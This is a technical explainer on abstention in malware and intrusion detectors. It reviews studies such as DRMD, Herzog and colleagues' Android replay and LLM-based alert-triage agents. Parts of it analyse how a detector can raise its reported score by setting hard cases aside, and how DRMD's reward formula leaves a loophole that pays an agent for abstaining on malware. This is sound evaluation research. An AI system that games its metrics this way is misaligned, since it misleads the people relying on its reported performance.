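The designers had to limit this tendency for the network to work at all. Without a limit, the network concentrated on part of the training set, and tended to settle on the wrong part, before it had learned to recognise basic features of images. To prevent this, they added a third output that must label every training image, gave it half the weight in training, and removed it afterwards.

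On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, an ordinary network got 6.79% of the images wrong when it classified all of them. When it set aside the 30% it was least certain about, its error rate on the rest was 0.42%. SelectiveNet, which was trained from the start to set aside the same share, reached 0.32%. Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out the hard images, and only a little came from learning to abstain during training.

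Coverage on new images also missed its target. Geifman and El-Yaniv set a confidence threshold at which the ordinary network decided 70% of its training images, but it then decided only 60% of the test images. It fell short by 10 to 14 points at every target they tried. SelectiveNet came closer, deciding 77% when the target was 70% and 91% when it was 95%. They corrected the coverage by resetting the threshold on a separate batch of unlabelled images. A malware team could do the same, but it would have to repeat the correction regularly because drift would make each batch out of date.

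Even a detector that meets its coverage target exactly could abstain on every malicious file. If it must decide 90% of the 10,000 files, it may set aside 1,000, and the set contains only 1,000 malicious files.

### A malware detector rewarded for abstaining

*DRMD* applies learned abstention to Android malware detection. For each training app, its detector (the "agent" in reinforcement learning terms) either gives a verdict or abstains, then receives a reward that depends on the true label.

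The agent earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Rewards and penalties are ten times as large for malicious apps, which make up about a tenth of the data. Both also grow over the training period, so an app from the twelfth month counts eleven times as much as one from the first. This pushes the agent to do well on recent malware.

The reward for abstaining depends on the verdict that the agent would otherwise have given. If that verdict was wrong, abstaining earns ten times the penalty it avoided. If it was right, the agent loses a tenth of the reward it passed up. These are the resulting rewards in the version accepted for AAAI, a large AI conference, before the adjustment for time and any flat charge for abstaining:

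| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Abstains, would have been right | Abstains, would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign app | +1 | −1 | −0.1 | +10 |
| Malicious app | +10 | −10 | −1 | +100 |

The largest reward in the table is for abstaining on a malicious app that the agent would have missed. It is ten times the reward for detecting a malicious app.

These numbers determine when abstaining earns the agent more than classifying an app. Let q be the chance that the app is malicious. Calling it clean earns (1 − q) − 10q on average, while abstaining earns 100q − 0.1(1 − q), which is more once q passes about 1%. Abstaining also earns more than calling the app malicious until q reaches 50%. An agent with accurate probabilities would therefore call apps clean below 1%, call them malicious above 50% and abstain in between. This fits the stated aim of encouraging the agent to abstain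 on apps that look benign but might not be. The policy is defensible for a company that examines the apps on which the agent abstains.

In the 10,000-file example, the reward strongly favours abstention. A detector earns 14,650 if it decides every file and 34,395 if it abstains on the 800 hard ones. Of the increase, 18,000 comes from the 180 malicious files that it would have missed. The reward is the same whether an analyst later finds those 180 files or nobody opens them.

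In theory, the formula also has a loophole. An agent whose second choice was always the wrong verdict could abstain on every malicious app and receive +100 each time. Training works against this because whenever the agent tries giving a verdict, it still earns more for the right one.

The preprint and accepted versions of *DRMD* give different formulas. In the preprint, from August 2025, the factors are reversed, so the penalty for withholding a correct verdict is ten times the reward for giving it, and the reward for avoiding an error is only a tenth of the penalty for making it. Under that rule, an agent with accurate probabilities would never abstain. The preprint's agent abstained often, so the experiments probably used the formula in the accepted version.

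Both versions also subtract a flat "rejection cost" from the reward for every abstention. The preprint lists values of 0, −0.1 and −1 for it, and subtracting a negative number would reward abstention. But the text describes a penalty, and the agent abstained less at −1 than at 0 in all four settings, so the extra minus sign looks like a mistake in the preprint. With a positive value, the formula in the accepted version penalizes abstention as described.

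The clearest evidence that the reward causes the abstentions comes from an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system one at a time. The preprint's agent first received the option to abstain without any reward attached to it, and then the reward. The experiment covered two collections of apps and two sets of features, with one run of each:

| Apps and features | Abstentions a month, option only | Abstentions a month, with reward | Average F1, before and after |
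|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023, 10,000 features | 0 | 80 | 60.4 → 64.6 |
| 2021–2023, 379 features | 0 | 655 | 45.2 → 51.3 |
| 2014–2018, 10,000 features | 0 | 237 | 59.3 → 60.8 |
| 2014–2018, 379 features | 0 | 585 | 50.8 → 56.1 |

The agent abstained on roughly 2% to 15% of the apps in an average month. It abstained much more with the smaller feature set, and the preprint suggests that it was less certain because it had less information about each app.

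The zeros make sense if an unrewarded abstention was worth nothing. For any app, the expected rewards for answering "clean" and "malicious" are equal in size and opposite in sign, so at least one is zero or higher and abstaining can't beat it. Under the loss that Cortes and colleagues use, a system abstains on everything if abstentions are worth nothing, because a correct verdict only avoids a penalty, whereas it earns the agent a point. Developers who copy an abstention penalty from one system to another could therefore get the opposite of what they intended.

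The accepted version of *DRMD* also tests abstention without a learned reject action. The agent can only label an app "clean" or "malicious", and at the end of each month the researchers set aside a fixed number of its least certain verdicts. On the 2021–2023 apps with 10,000 features, its average F1 over five runs was 63.3 when it classified every app, 67.1 when they set aside 100 apps a month and 75.0 when they set aside 400. The agent was not retrained between months, so the whole rise of nearly 12 points came from leaving out about 9% of the apps. In the preprint, which reported a single run, F1 rose from 60.78 to 74.91.

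Abstaining did not automatically raise the score, however. The best conventional classifier in the same comparison scored 64.5 with no abstentions and only 65.0 with 400 a month. The agent was no better at classifying the full set, but it was much better at identifying its own mistakes, which is a real skill. *DRMD* reports average gains over conventional classifiers of 8.66 points without the reject action and 10.90 with it. These gains partly reflect that skill and do not measure how much more malware the agent catches.

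In some of the preprint's experiments, abstaining also gave the agent new training data, because the apps it set aside were labelled and used to retrain it. With the 10,000-feature set, the agent in this setup abstained on only about five or six apps a month, and its average F1 fell from 67.4 to 62.2 on the newer apps and from 61.1 to 54.7 on the older ones. The best F1 scores for this feature set in that ablation were 79.0 on the newer apps and 74.4 on the older ones, achieved when the researchers guaranteed 400 newly labelled apps a month regardless of how often the agent abstained.

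## What do tests of malware and intrusion detectors show?

Herzog and colleagues tested sixteen combinations of an Android malware detector and a confidence score. In nine of them, F1 was lower on the apps that remained after abstaining. The detectors identified their own errors better than chance, but many also abstained on threats they had correctly detected, and they made most of their errors with fairly high confidence.

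### Three years of Android apps

Herzog and colleagues trained ten detectors on 67,953 apps from 2021, then replayed the 157,012 apps that arrived over the next three years. They counted an app as malicious if at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it, and left out apps that only one product flagged. Two of the detectors had two confidence scores each, and four versions of Transcendent brought the total to sixteen combinations, each run five times.

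Every month of the replay had the same steps:

1. Take the detector's uncertainty scores from the previous six months and set the threshold so that about 2,400 of those apps lie above it, an average of 400 a month.
2. Let the detector classify the new month's apps and abstain on any app above the threshold.
3. At the end of the month, give the detector labels for 400 apps it was unsure about, and retrain it.

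The threshold depends only on past scores, so a company could set it without true labels, which it mostly wouldn't have. A threshold based on past scores can produce more or fewer abstentions than the target of 400. The first six months served only to set the first threshold, so the results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

The detectors did poorly on these apps. Without abstaining, the best one had an average F1 of 43.5% and the worst 26.8%. Their accuracy would have looked much better, since a typical detector misclassified only 8.1% of the apps.

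A useful confidence score should rank a detector's errors among its least certain verdicts. Depending on the score, the 400 least certain apps each month included between 17.2% and 30.6% of that month's errors, compared with 11.7% expected for 400 apps chosen at random. Even with the best score, more than two-thirds of the errors were outside that group.

If 3,400 apps arrive in a month and the detector misjudges 8.1% of them, it makes about 275 errors. Setting aside the 400 least certain apps according to the best of the sixteen scores removes 84 of those errors and leaves 191 among the other 3,000, so accuracy on the kept apps rises from 91.9% to 93.6%. With the worst score, it removes 47 errors and leaves 228, so accuracy rises to 92.4%. The real detectors separated hard files from easy ones far less cleanly than the 10,000-file example assumed.

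### Why abstaining lowered F1

For each of the sixteen scores, setting aside the 400 least certain apps would have raised accuracy on average, because those apps accounted for a disproportionate share of the errors. F1 is harder to raise because losing correct detections lowers it.

These are some of the results under the monthly thresholds:

| Detector and confidence score | F1, all apps | F1, kept apps | Apps set aside |
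|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, its own probability | 38.5% | 31.1% | 9.9% |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent | 38.4% | 45.4% | 11.4% |
| HCC, its own probability | 39.1% | 25.8% | 10.2% |
| HCC, comparison with similar apps | 39.1% | 43.2% | 16.2% |
| CADE, distance from known groups | 38.3% | 42.5% | 12.7% |
| *DRMD*'s agent, its own preference | 43.5% | 43.6% | 10.3% |

The two HCC rows come from the same neural network and the same verdicts, and differ only in the confidence score. One version uses the probability the network assigns to its own answer. The other compares each app with its 1,023 nearest neighbours among the labelled apps, and gives the verdict low confidence if apps with the same label are far away or apps with the other label are close. Changing the score turned a loss of 13.3 points into a gain of 4.1.

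Using HCC's own probability to choose which cases to set aside must have removed many correct detections. Herzog and colleagues explain that this happens when a score rates both borderline alarms and "clean" verdicts as doubtful.

The comparison with similar apps was worse at finding HCC's errors. The 400 apps it ranked least certain contained 17.2% of those errors, compared with 27.4% when apps were ranked by the network's own probability. A developer who chose between the two scores by F1 on the kept apps would pick the comparison with similar apps, even though it finds fewer errors.

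Part of the gain also came from abstaining more often. In a separate run, Herzog and colleagues set the threshold only once, in the first half of 2022. HCC with the neighbour comparison set aside 1,159 apps a month, or 38% of all arrivals, and gained 14.6 points of F1. When they reset the threshold every month, it set aside 570 apps a month and gained 4.1 points.

But abstaining more often didn't generally help. Across all sixteen combinations, the frozen thresholds set aside an average of 301 apps a month and lowered F1 by 2.3 points, while the monthly thresholds set aside 417 and lowered F1 by 4.8 points.

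The worst result, a drop of 35.5 points for CADE when it used its own probability, is hard to interpret. So many apps had identical scores that the threshold could not separate them properly, and in 31 of the 150 monthly results the detector made a decision on fewer than 20 apps. Herzog and colleagues left those months out of the average. The overall pattern doesn't depend on this case. When they repeated the test with 50, 100 and 200 labels and abstentions a month, ten of the sixteen combinations lost F1 each time.

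All four versions of Transcendent gained between 6.0 and 7.0 points, and Barbero and colleagues' own results also showed gains. The thresholds here came from past scores alone, not from a search for the highest F1, so some of the gain seems to come from the credibility measure itself.

### Errors that abstention misses

Abstaining on uncertain cases doesn't prevent errors the detector is sure of, and for some scores the verdicts ranked most certain were wrong most often. Among the 1% of apps that CADE's distance score ranked as most certain, 16.8% of the verdicts were wrong, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1%.

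Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because the confident errors become a larger share of CADE's decisions as it decides on fewer apps. Its error rate was above 8.1% whenever it decided on less than about 35% of apps. A developer who had it decide on only the 20% of apps with its highest confidence scores would therefore report lower accuracy than a typical detector that never abstained.

CADE's design helps explain how this can happen. Its network turns each app into a point and measures how far the point lies from the centre of each known group (the benign apps or a malware family). If the distance is typical for any of these groups, the app counts as familiar. A separate classifier then decides whether the app is malicious. The score therefore measures whether the app resembles the training data, not whether the verdict is right.

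Suppose a malicious torch app requests no unusual permissions and downloads its harmful code only after installation. Because its features match those of harmless torch apps, the classifier labels it clean, the rejector accepts the label, and no analyst sees the app. The miss still counts against the detector, because the app is in the kept set.

*DRMD*'s agent had a milder form of the problem. It misclassified 13.0% of the 1% of apps it was surest about, but only 5.5% of the surest 10%. DeepDrebin, a simple neural network, misclassified only 3.9% of its surest 25%, but its F1 still fell by 7.4 points when it abstained. Ranking errors well therefore doesn't guarantee a higher F1 on the apps a classifier keeps.

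Most of the scores also became less reliable over time. Herzog and colleagues measured how often a wrong verdict has a higher uncertainty than a right one, where 50% is chance. This figure tended to fall for thirteen of the sixteen combinations. For HCC's neighbour comparison, it fell from 62% in the first six months to 48% in the last six, so by the end the score was useless for finding errors. The method's average F1 on the kept apps over the whole period was still higher than without abstention, so anyone who looked only at that average would miss the decline.

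These results reflect ordinary drift in Android apps. The test included no apps that attackers had designed to make the detector confident, and the attack on an antivirus engine that Hoffman recounts suggests such apps could do more damage. The replay also assumed that analysts label apps correctly and immediately, which makes retraining look easier than it is.

### Conflicting results for DRMD

*DRMD* reports that abstaining helps its agent a great deal, while Herzog and colleagues find almost no effect on it. The closest comparison is between two tests in which the agent retrained on 400 newly labelled apps a month, used 10,000 features and had no reject action of its own:

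| | *DRMD*'s own test | Herzog and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus detections needed to count as malware | 4 | 2 |
| Test period | 2022–2023 | July 2022 to December 2024 |
| Choice of apps to set aside | The 400 least certain, at the month's end | Threshold set before the month, about 365 apps |
| Runs | 1 | 5 |
| Average F1, without and with abstention | 77.4% → 86.0% | 43.5% → 43.6% |

The gain in *DRMD* is unlikely to be the result of a single lucky run, because F1 also rose by 4 to 6 points in the paper's three other combinations of apps and features.

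The timing of the threshold doesn't seem to explain the gap. Herzog and colleagues tested whether it helps to see the whole month's scores before choosing which apps to set aside. When they set aside the 400 least certain apps at the end of the month, F1 on the kept apps was 1.8 points lower on average across the sixteen combinations than with thresholds set in advance. They also tried two other ways of setting the threshold in advance, and the agent gained less than one point with either.

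The agent's lower starting score may explain some of it. Abstaining on a group of alarms raises F1 only if the share of genuine alarms in the group is below F/(2 − F), where F is the F1 before abstaining. That limit is 63% for the first test's F1 of 77.4% and 28% for the second test's 43.5%. If half of the doubtful alarms are genuine, abstaining on them raises F1 in the first test and lowers it in the second.

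This can't be the whole explanation, because Transcendent gained 6 to 7 points from even lower starting scores. The labels may also matter, since disputed apps that only two or three antivirus products flag count as malware in one test but not in the other. The training differed too. Herzog and colleagues switched off the larger rewards for recent apps and retrained the agent on all its labelled apps, while *DRMD* describes retraining on a window of the newest ones. Nobody has established which of these differences matters. Running the same agent on the same apps under both labelling rules would be a good start.

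### Malware on real computers

The Android detectors examine an app without running it. Other detectors watch what a program does as it runs, such as which files it creates and which other programs it starts. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested these detectors on recordings from real Windows computers.

An antivirus company had made the recordings in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. They covered about 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs, all of which the company's earlier checks had failed to classify, so the malicious ones had infected their users' computers. Kaya and colleagues also collected recordings of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs in sandboxes, which are controlled environments for running suspicious software. They trained on programs first seen before April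 2018, tested on later ones, and counted a program as malicious if more than five antivirus products flagged it.

The main measure was recall, the share of malware caught, with each detector set to raise a false alarm on 1% of the benign programs. A detector trained and tested in the same sandbox caught about 95% of the malware, but the same type of detector caught only 16.7% on real computers. Both figures overstate performance because each is an average of the twenty models that did best on the test data.

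Kaya and colleagues then tried to improve the sandbox-trained detector by letting it abstain. They used ReAct, a method that adjusts the signals in a neural network's second-to-last layer to make its probabilities better reflect how unfamiliar an input is. They set a threshold that rejected a fixed share of the sandbox recordings, then applied it to the recordings from real computers. The last column below is recall on the kept recordings multiplied by threat coverage.

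| Sandbox recordings set aside | Malicious recordings set aside, real computers | Benign recordings set aside, real computers | Recall on kept recordings | Share of all malicious recordings caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 5% | 31.1% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 13.9% |
| 15% | 67.7% | 46.4% | 25.6% | 8.3% |

Recall on the kept recordings rose by about 9 points, which Kaya and colleagues round to 10. To get there, the detector had to set aside two thirds of the malicious recordings. If nobody reviewed those, it would catch about half as much malware as before. (The starting figure is an average over several models, so the comparison is approximate.)

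False alarms also fell by almost half, because the 1% limit applied only to the benign recordings that the detector kept. Some of the detections were therefore lost in exchange for fewer false alarms.

The threshold was meant to reject 15% of recordings, but outside the sandbox it rejected nearly half of the benign recordings from real computers. Earlier research on drift had found that rejected samples were mostly malware. The rejector seems to have reacted to the change of environment as much as to the difficulty of the malware, so analysts would have received many benign programs along with the threats.

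On recordings from a second sandbox, the detector achieved a similar rise in recall while setting aside a much smaller share of the malicious recordings. It set aside 22% of them, and its recall on the rest rose from about 70% to 79%. But the share of all malicious recordings that it caught still fell to about 62%.

### Network traffic and security alerts

Intrusion detection systems monitor network traffic and raise alerts about suspicious activity. Studies of abstention in intrusion detection differ in what they count as a case, which affects what their accuracy figures mean.

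*Fine-grained TLS services classification with reject option* (2022) studies the related problem of identifying which online service an encrypted connection belongs to. It describes abstention as a way to improve predictions by leaving some connections unlabelled, so the improvement is measured only on the labelled ones. A typical threshold rejects 5% of connections from known services but does not limit how many connections from unknown services the classifier may reject.

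A classifier that identifies mobile apps can reasonably abstain on connections that aren't distinctive, because an app usually opens several and the classifier can identify it from the others. But an attack may leave a trace in only one connection, and a classifier that abstains on that connection may miss the attack.

*IDPS Signature Classification with a Reject Option* (2022) applies abstention to the classification of signatures, the rules that intrusion detection and prevention systems use to recognise malicious traffic. Accuracy on this task is measured per signature rather than per attack. One signature may match thousands of connections and another none, so a classifier could classify 95% of the signatures and still abstain on those that produce most of the alerts.

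*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) describes a system that either assigns an alert to one technique in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, or abstains and passes the alert to an analyst. An answer counts as correct if it matches the label in the test data. The researchers produced these labels by translating the dataset's own attack categories into ATT&CK techniques, and no analyst independently confirmed them. The method can be added to any classifier, including a language model, but the researchers warn that language models often make confident errors. Abstention based on their probabilities could then miss errors in the same way as CADE's distance score.

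Companies also use language models for alert triage, the task of deciding which alerts deserve an analyst's time. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one model investigates an alert, another challenges its conclusion and a third acts as judge. The judge may withhold a verdict while the investigation continues, but it must finish by choosing either "true positive", which sends the alert to an analyst, or "false positive", which closes it, possibly without human review.

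This design has no final verdict of "inconclusive". When there is little evidence, the judge's instructions require it to choose the more likely answer and report a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7. They also make it harder to close an alert than to escalate it. To close one, the judge needs evidence that the activity was harmless, or an alert that contains no sign of an attack. Finding no related threats elsewhere isn't enough, because the alert itself may be the only evidence.

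Escalation can therefore do the work of abstention under the name "true positive", and its effect on the score depends on how the evaluation counts it. Suppose the 10,000 files from the earlier example are alerts, and the system escalates the 800 hard ones:

| Treatment of the 800 hard alerts | Accuracy | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides them | 95.71% | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| It escalates them, and the score leaves them out | 98.92% | 93.3% | 98.0% |
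| It escalates them, and the score counts them as "malicious" | 94.01% | 76.7% | 98.6% |

If an escalation counts as a "malicious" verdict, escalating the hard alerts lowers accuracy and F1, because 500 of the 800 are harmless. But recall rises to 98.6%, even though the system hasn't identified which of the 800 are attacks. A system that escalated every alert would have a recall of 100%.

The same applies to the false negative rate, the share of attacks that a system wrongly closes. A system could bring this rate to zero by escalating every alert, so a low rate means little unless it is reported with the reduction in analysts' work, which shows how many alerts the system settled. *CORTEX* (2025), which presents another triage system built from language models, says that earlier automated systems reported both low false negative rates and a meaningful reduction in analysts' work. One of them,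 AACT, learns from analysts' past actions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones.

Even a system with only two verdicts can leave hard cases out of its score. An investigation may time out or fail before the judge reaches a verdict. If the evaluation drops unfinished investigations, and difficult alerts are more likely to end that way, accuracy rises for the same reason as it does with an explicit reject option.

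### Deployed products

None of these tests documents a deployed detector that avoids hard cases to improve its score, and there still seems to be no public report of one.

Deployed products do leave hard cases undecided. Kaya and colleagues used recordings of programs that a commercial product's earlier checks could not classify and had passed on to its behavioural monitoring. About 900 of these programs turned out to be malicious. But such products are meant to pass on difficult programs, and nothing suggests that the company did so to raise a published figure.

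The absence of reports that products avoid hard cases is only weak evidence that they don't. To show that a product does this, someone would need to know which cases it set aside and which of those were malicious, and customers rarely have that information.

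## What happens to the threats that are set aside?

When a detector sets cases aside, the harm depends on what happens to them next. Barbero and colleagues point out that analysts may inspect these cases, or other software may analyse them further. A security system may also release or block them without further checks.

In the 10,000-file example, the detector abstains on 800 hard files, 300 of them malicious. Among the other 9,200 files, it catches 686 threats and raises 85 false alarms. The table below counts a released file as a clean verdict and a blocked file as a malicious one, so its accuracy column covers all 10,000 files.

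| What happens to the 800 hard files | Share of all malware caught | False alarms | Accuracy over all files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector decides them | 80.6% | 235 | 95.71% |
| Analysts review them all correctly | 98.6% | 85 | 99.01% |
| Analysts review a random half, and the system releases the rest | 83.6% | 85 | 97.51% |
| The system releases them all | 68.6% | 85 | 96.01% |
| The system blocks them all | 98.6% | 585 | 94.01% |

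Kept-set accuracy is 98.92% in each of the last four rows. A customer who sees only that figure can't tell whether the whole system catches 98.6% of the malware or 68.6%.

Releasing all 800 hard files lets through 120 more threats than letting the detector classify them, yet accuracy over all files rises from 95.71% to 96.01%. The detector would have raised 150 false alarms and 120 genuine ones on these files, so releasing them removes 150 errors and adds 120. Releasing a group of files raises overall accuracy whenever fewer than half of the detector's alarms in the group are genuine. A system can therefore score higher by letting its hard cases through, even when accuracy is measured over every file.

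Blocking all 800 files stops the 300 threats but also 500 harmless files. That may be acceptable for email attachments that can wait an hour but unacceptable for a program that a hospital is using.

If the system releases every hard file that analysts don't review, analysts who choose files at random must review at least 40% of the hard files, or 320, to catch as much malware as the detector would have caught by classifying them all. Starting with the files that the detector would have called malicious works slightly better. With 400 reviews, it raises the share of malware caught from 83.6% to about 85%. The gain is small because the detector does poorly on these files. Of the files it would have called malicious, 44% are malicious, compared with 34% of those it would have called clean.

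### When reviewers make mistakes

Analysts also make mistakes, and the effect depends on what the system does with unreviewed cases. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who recognise 90% of real attacks. When they review all alerts instead of 12%, the false alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls from 97.1% to 88.5%. The figures fit a system that acts on every alert unless an analyst cancels it, so more reviews mean more chances to cancel an alert about a real attack.

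The same analysts would find 270 of the 300 hard threats in the 10,000-file example. If the system blocks set-aside files by default, their reviews lower the share of malware caught from 98.6% to 95.6%, but also greatly reduce false alarms. If it releases them by default, the reviews raise that share from 68.6% to 95.6%.

Having software label these cases risks training it on its own errors. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector made of five models that update themselves as new apps arrive. When an app looks unfamiliar to some of the models, DroidEvolver ignores their votes, labels the app by the votes of the others and trains on that label. This kept its performance stable, though mediocre, for most of a two-year test. In the last four months, wrong labels made the models worse, which led to more wrong labels.

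### How many cases can analysts review?

Barbero and colleagues judged Transcendent's workload against an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day. They attribute the estimate to Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015). *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, the paper they cite, used 80 reviews a day as the budget for an experiment and did not measure what companies can handle. The reviewer in the experiment was a program that looked up each file's results from antivirus scans run at least eight months after the file first appeared.

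Transcendent's average of 26 set-aside apps a day is also a poor guide to workload, because it depends on the size of the sample. Barbero and colleagues collected about 259,000 apps over five years, or roughly 140 a day, so Transcendent set aside nearly a fifth of them. Security companies receive far more files. Miller and colleagues cite a 2014 figure of more than 300,000 a day for the antivirus company McAfee. At the same rate, Transcendent would set aside more than 50,000 of those files a day.

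Whether a team can cope therefore depends on how quickly the files arrive. If the 10,000 files in the example arrive over a month, the 800 hard ones average about 27 a day, and analysts who can review 80 a day have time to spare. If all 10,000 arrive in one day, the analysts can review only a tenth of the hard files that day. If they choose which to review at random and the system releases the unreviewed hard files, it catches 71.6% of the malware.

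Still, the experiment shows how valuable a small number of reviews can be. Miller and colleagues used 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between 2012 and 2014, and retrained their detector every week. With the false positive rate held at 0.5%, it caught this much of the malware:

| Reviews | Malware caught |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| 10 a day | 77% |
| 80 a day | 89% |
| 80 a day, by a reviewer who misses 10% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign files | 82% |

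The benefit of extra reviews began to level off at about 80 a day. With that many reviews, the detector also caught 42% of the malicious files that every antivirus product had missed when the files first appeared.

These reviews improved later versions of the detector but did not determine what happened to the reviewed files. Among files that antivirus products had not flagged, Miller and colleagues reviewed those their own detector rated most suspicious, except any it was already confident enough to label malicious. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their full method caught 17 percentage points more malware than one that reviewed the files the detector was least sure about. If a detector abstains when it is unsure, reviewing the cases it sets aside may therefore not be the best use of analysts' time.

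The more recent *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports that large operations receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed break-ins. If the first analyst closes an alert, it may never be reviewed again. The paper does not measure how many set-aside cases analysts leave unopened, and there seems to be no public figure for the share that nobody ever reviews.

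*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) compares ways of choosing which alerts to escalate, using 74,909 real alerts that analysts had labelled. Because analysts are in short supply and every unnecessary escalation can delay a more serious investigation, the paper limits how many harmless alerts each method may send them.

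Many of the alerts were near-duplicates. The test set contained only 503 distinct combinations of features, so the evaluation mainly ranks groups of similar alerts. Grouping could let analysts settle many cases with one review. In *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware*, Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti (2018) took a similar approach to the files that a security company receives in one day, grouping them by behaviour so that people could check the groups. The risk is that a new attack with the same recorded features as a group of harmless alerts will also be judged harmless.

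Abedlhussain and Lyapuntsova (2026), in *Increasing the effectiveness of threat detection*, warn that the workloads of automated sandboxes, like manual review queues, are growing faster than analysts' capacity. They tested a policy that blocks files with high scores, clears files with low scores and sends the rest to a sandbox. In their two hardest tests, the sandbox received 20.9% and 7.35% of the files.

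Those shares exactly match the shares of files that the detector did not block, so it cleared none. The sandbox load stayed low because each test had only 119 harmless files among about 3,000. In the 10,000-file example, a detector that cleared nothing would send almost all of the 9,000 harmless files to the sandbox.

### Why the queue grows as the detector weakens

A detector that abstains on unfamiliar files will abstain more often as software changes, because more files fall below a threshold set on older data. The number of files analysts can review doesn't grow to match. In Barbero and colleagues' tests, Transcendent's abstention rate rose gradually on Android apps, but on Windows programs it jumped in the sixth month, when a wave of unfamiliar malware arrived. Analysts would therefore have had the most files to review when new attacks were most common.

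A small increase in abstentions can create a long queue. Suppose 1,000 files arrive each day, the detector sets aside 8% of them, and analysts can review 80 a day. If drift raises the abstention rate to 10%, the queue grows by 20 files a day. After a month, 600 files are waiting, and a new file waits more than a week for review. After three months, the wait is more than three weeks.

Slow reviews also weaken the detector, because it needs their labels to retrain. Miller and colleagues measured the effect of late labels in an experiment without reviewers, with the false positive rate held at 1%. The detector caught 76% of the malware when it trained only on the antivirus results available at the time. It caught 80% when it received correct labels four weeks after each file appeared, 84% when they came after one week, and 92% with no delay.

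These effects can form a loop in which a weaker detector abstains more, the queue lengthens, labels arrive later and the detector weakens further. Miller and colleagues tested only the effect of late labels, so the full loop is an inference. A team can break the loop by adding reviewers, retraining on a selection of the waiting files or accepting more errors from the detector.

### Delay when the verdict is right

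Even if analysts classify every file correctly, they may do so too late. If the system lets files run while they await review, the 98.6% in the first table would include threats that analysts identify weeks after the damage. If the system holds the files instead, the owners of the 500 harmless ones have to wait.

In 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a breach that affected more than 6 million people. The case shows how much a delayed response can matter, although it involved a correct alert and not an abstention. According to the ICO's *Capita fined 14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), Capita's systems raised a high-priority alert no more than ten minutes after the breach began. The company aimed to deal with such alerts in an hour, but 58 hours went by before it took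 proper action. Its security team was understaffed and had fallen well short of its response targets for at least six months before the attack.

The ICO, the UK's data regulator, concluded that Capita could probably have prevented the data theft and the ransomware that followed by isolating the infected device within four hours, the law firm Ropes & Gray reports in *UK's ICO issues a 14 million fine for poor data security*. Capita's team often had one analyst per shift. Inside Privacy's *ICO fines Capita 14 million over 2023 data breach* adds that Capita failed to classify and escalate the alert properly, and that the ICO found the slow response to be one cause of the damage. *CORTEX* cites the breach of the US retailer Target as another example of warnings getting lost among too many others.

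### How attackers respond

A detector can look more resistant to disguised attacks because it abstains on them. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, measure a classifier with two error rates:

- Nominal error is the share of ordinary cases that the classifier misjudges or abstains on.
- Adversarial error is the share of cases altered by an attacker that it misjudges. An abstention doesn't count as an error.

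*Playing it Safe* (2019) proves that when a classifier abstains on a wider range of cases, its nominal error rises and its adversarial error falls. The wider range includes some ordinary cases that the classifier would have judged correctly, which now count as nominal errors, and some altered cases that it would have misjudged, which no longer count as adversarial errors. Four classifiers trained on images of handwritten digits showed the same pattern. The paper also notes that a classifier that always abstains has a nominal error of 100% and an adversarial error of 0%.

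Al Makdah and colleagues argue that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer, giving the example of a self-driving car that asks a person to take over. Their argument depends on someone taking over. Suppose attackers disguised all 300 of the hard malicious files. If the classifier abstains on them, the adversarial error falls from 60% to 0%. But if the system then releases them, the number of disguised threats that get through rises from 180 to 300.

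The analysis also treats the attacks as fixed, but real attackers adapt to the system. If the system releases files it can't classify, attackers can get a malicious file through without making it look clean. They only need to make it hard to classify or prevent the detector from examining it, and attackers do exploit the documented limits of scanners. They can also overload reviewers with doubtful cases. In the example, 400 random reviews of the 800 hard files find 150 threats. If an attacker added 800 harmless files that looked suspicious, the same number of reviews would find only 75.

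Abstention can also make attacks take more effort. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models this as a game with two moves. The defender first announces which cases it will clear, reject or abstain on. The attacker then changes how a program looks, but not what it does, and larger changes take more effort. The attacker gains 1 if the defender clears the program, and nothing if the defender rejects it or abstains. The defender loses 1 for each wrong verdict and a fixed amount c for each abstention.

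In this game, the option to abstain never increases the defender's loss if the defender uses it optimally, because the defender can always choose never to abstain. This result doesn't apply when a developer sets the abstention threshold to raise accuracy on the cases the classifier keeps.

Alkarmi and colleagues work through a case in which programs are spread evenly along a line from −2 to 2. Those below 0 are malicious and those above 0 are harmless. Suppose it is worth moving a program by up to 1 to get it cleared:

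1. Without abstention, the defender clears every program that appears at 0 or above. Attackers move all the malicious programs between −1 and 0 up to 0, and they pass. These are a quarter of all programs, so the defender's average loss is 0.25.
2. The defender then abstains on every program that appears between −1 and 1. A malicious program must now reach 1 to pass, and the move would cost more than it gains, so attackers leave their programs as they are.
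3. The owners of harmless programs between 0 and 1 do find it worthwhile to move them up to 1, where the defender clears them.
4. The defender abstains only on the malicious programs between −1 and 0. If c is 0.2, its average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

This is the defender's best policy for any c below 0.5. Its kept-set accuracy is 100% and its coverage is 75%, but its threat coverage is only 50%. High accuracy with low threat coverage therefore doesn't prove that a detector is avoiding hard cases to raise its score.

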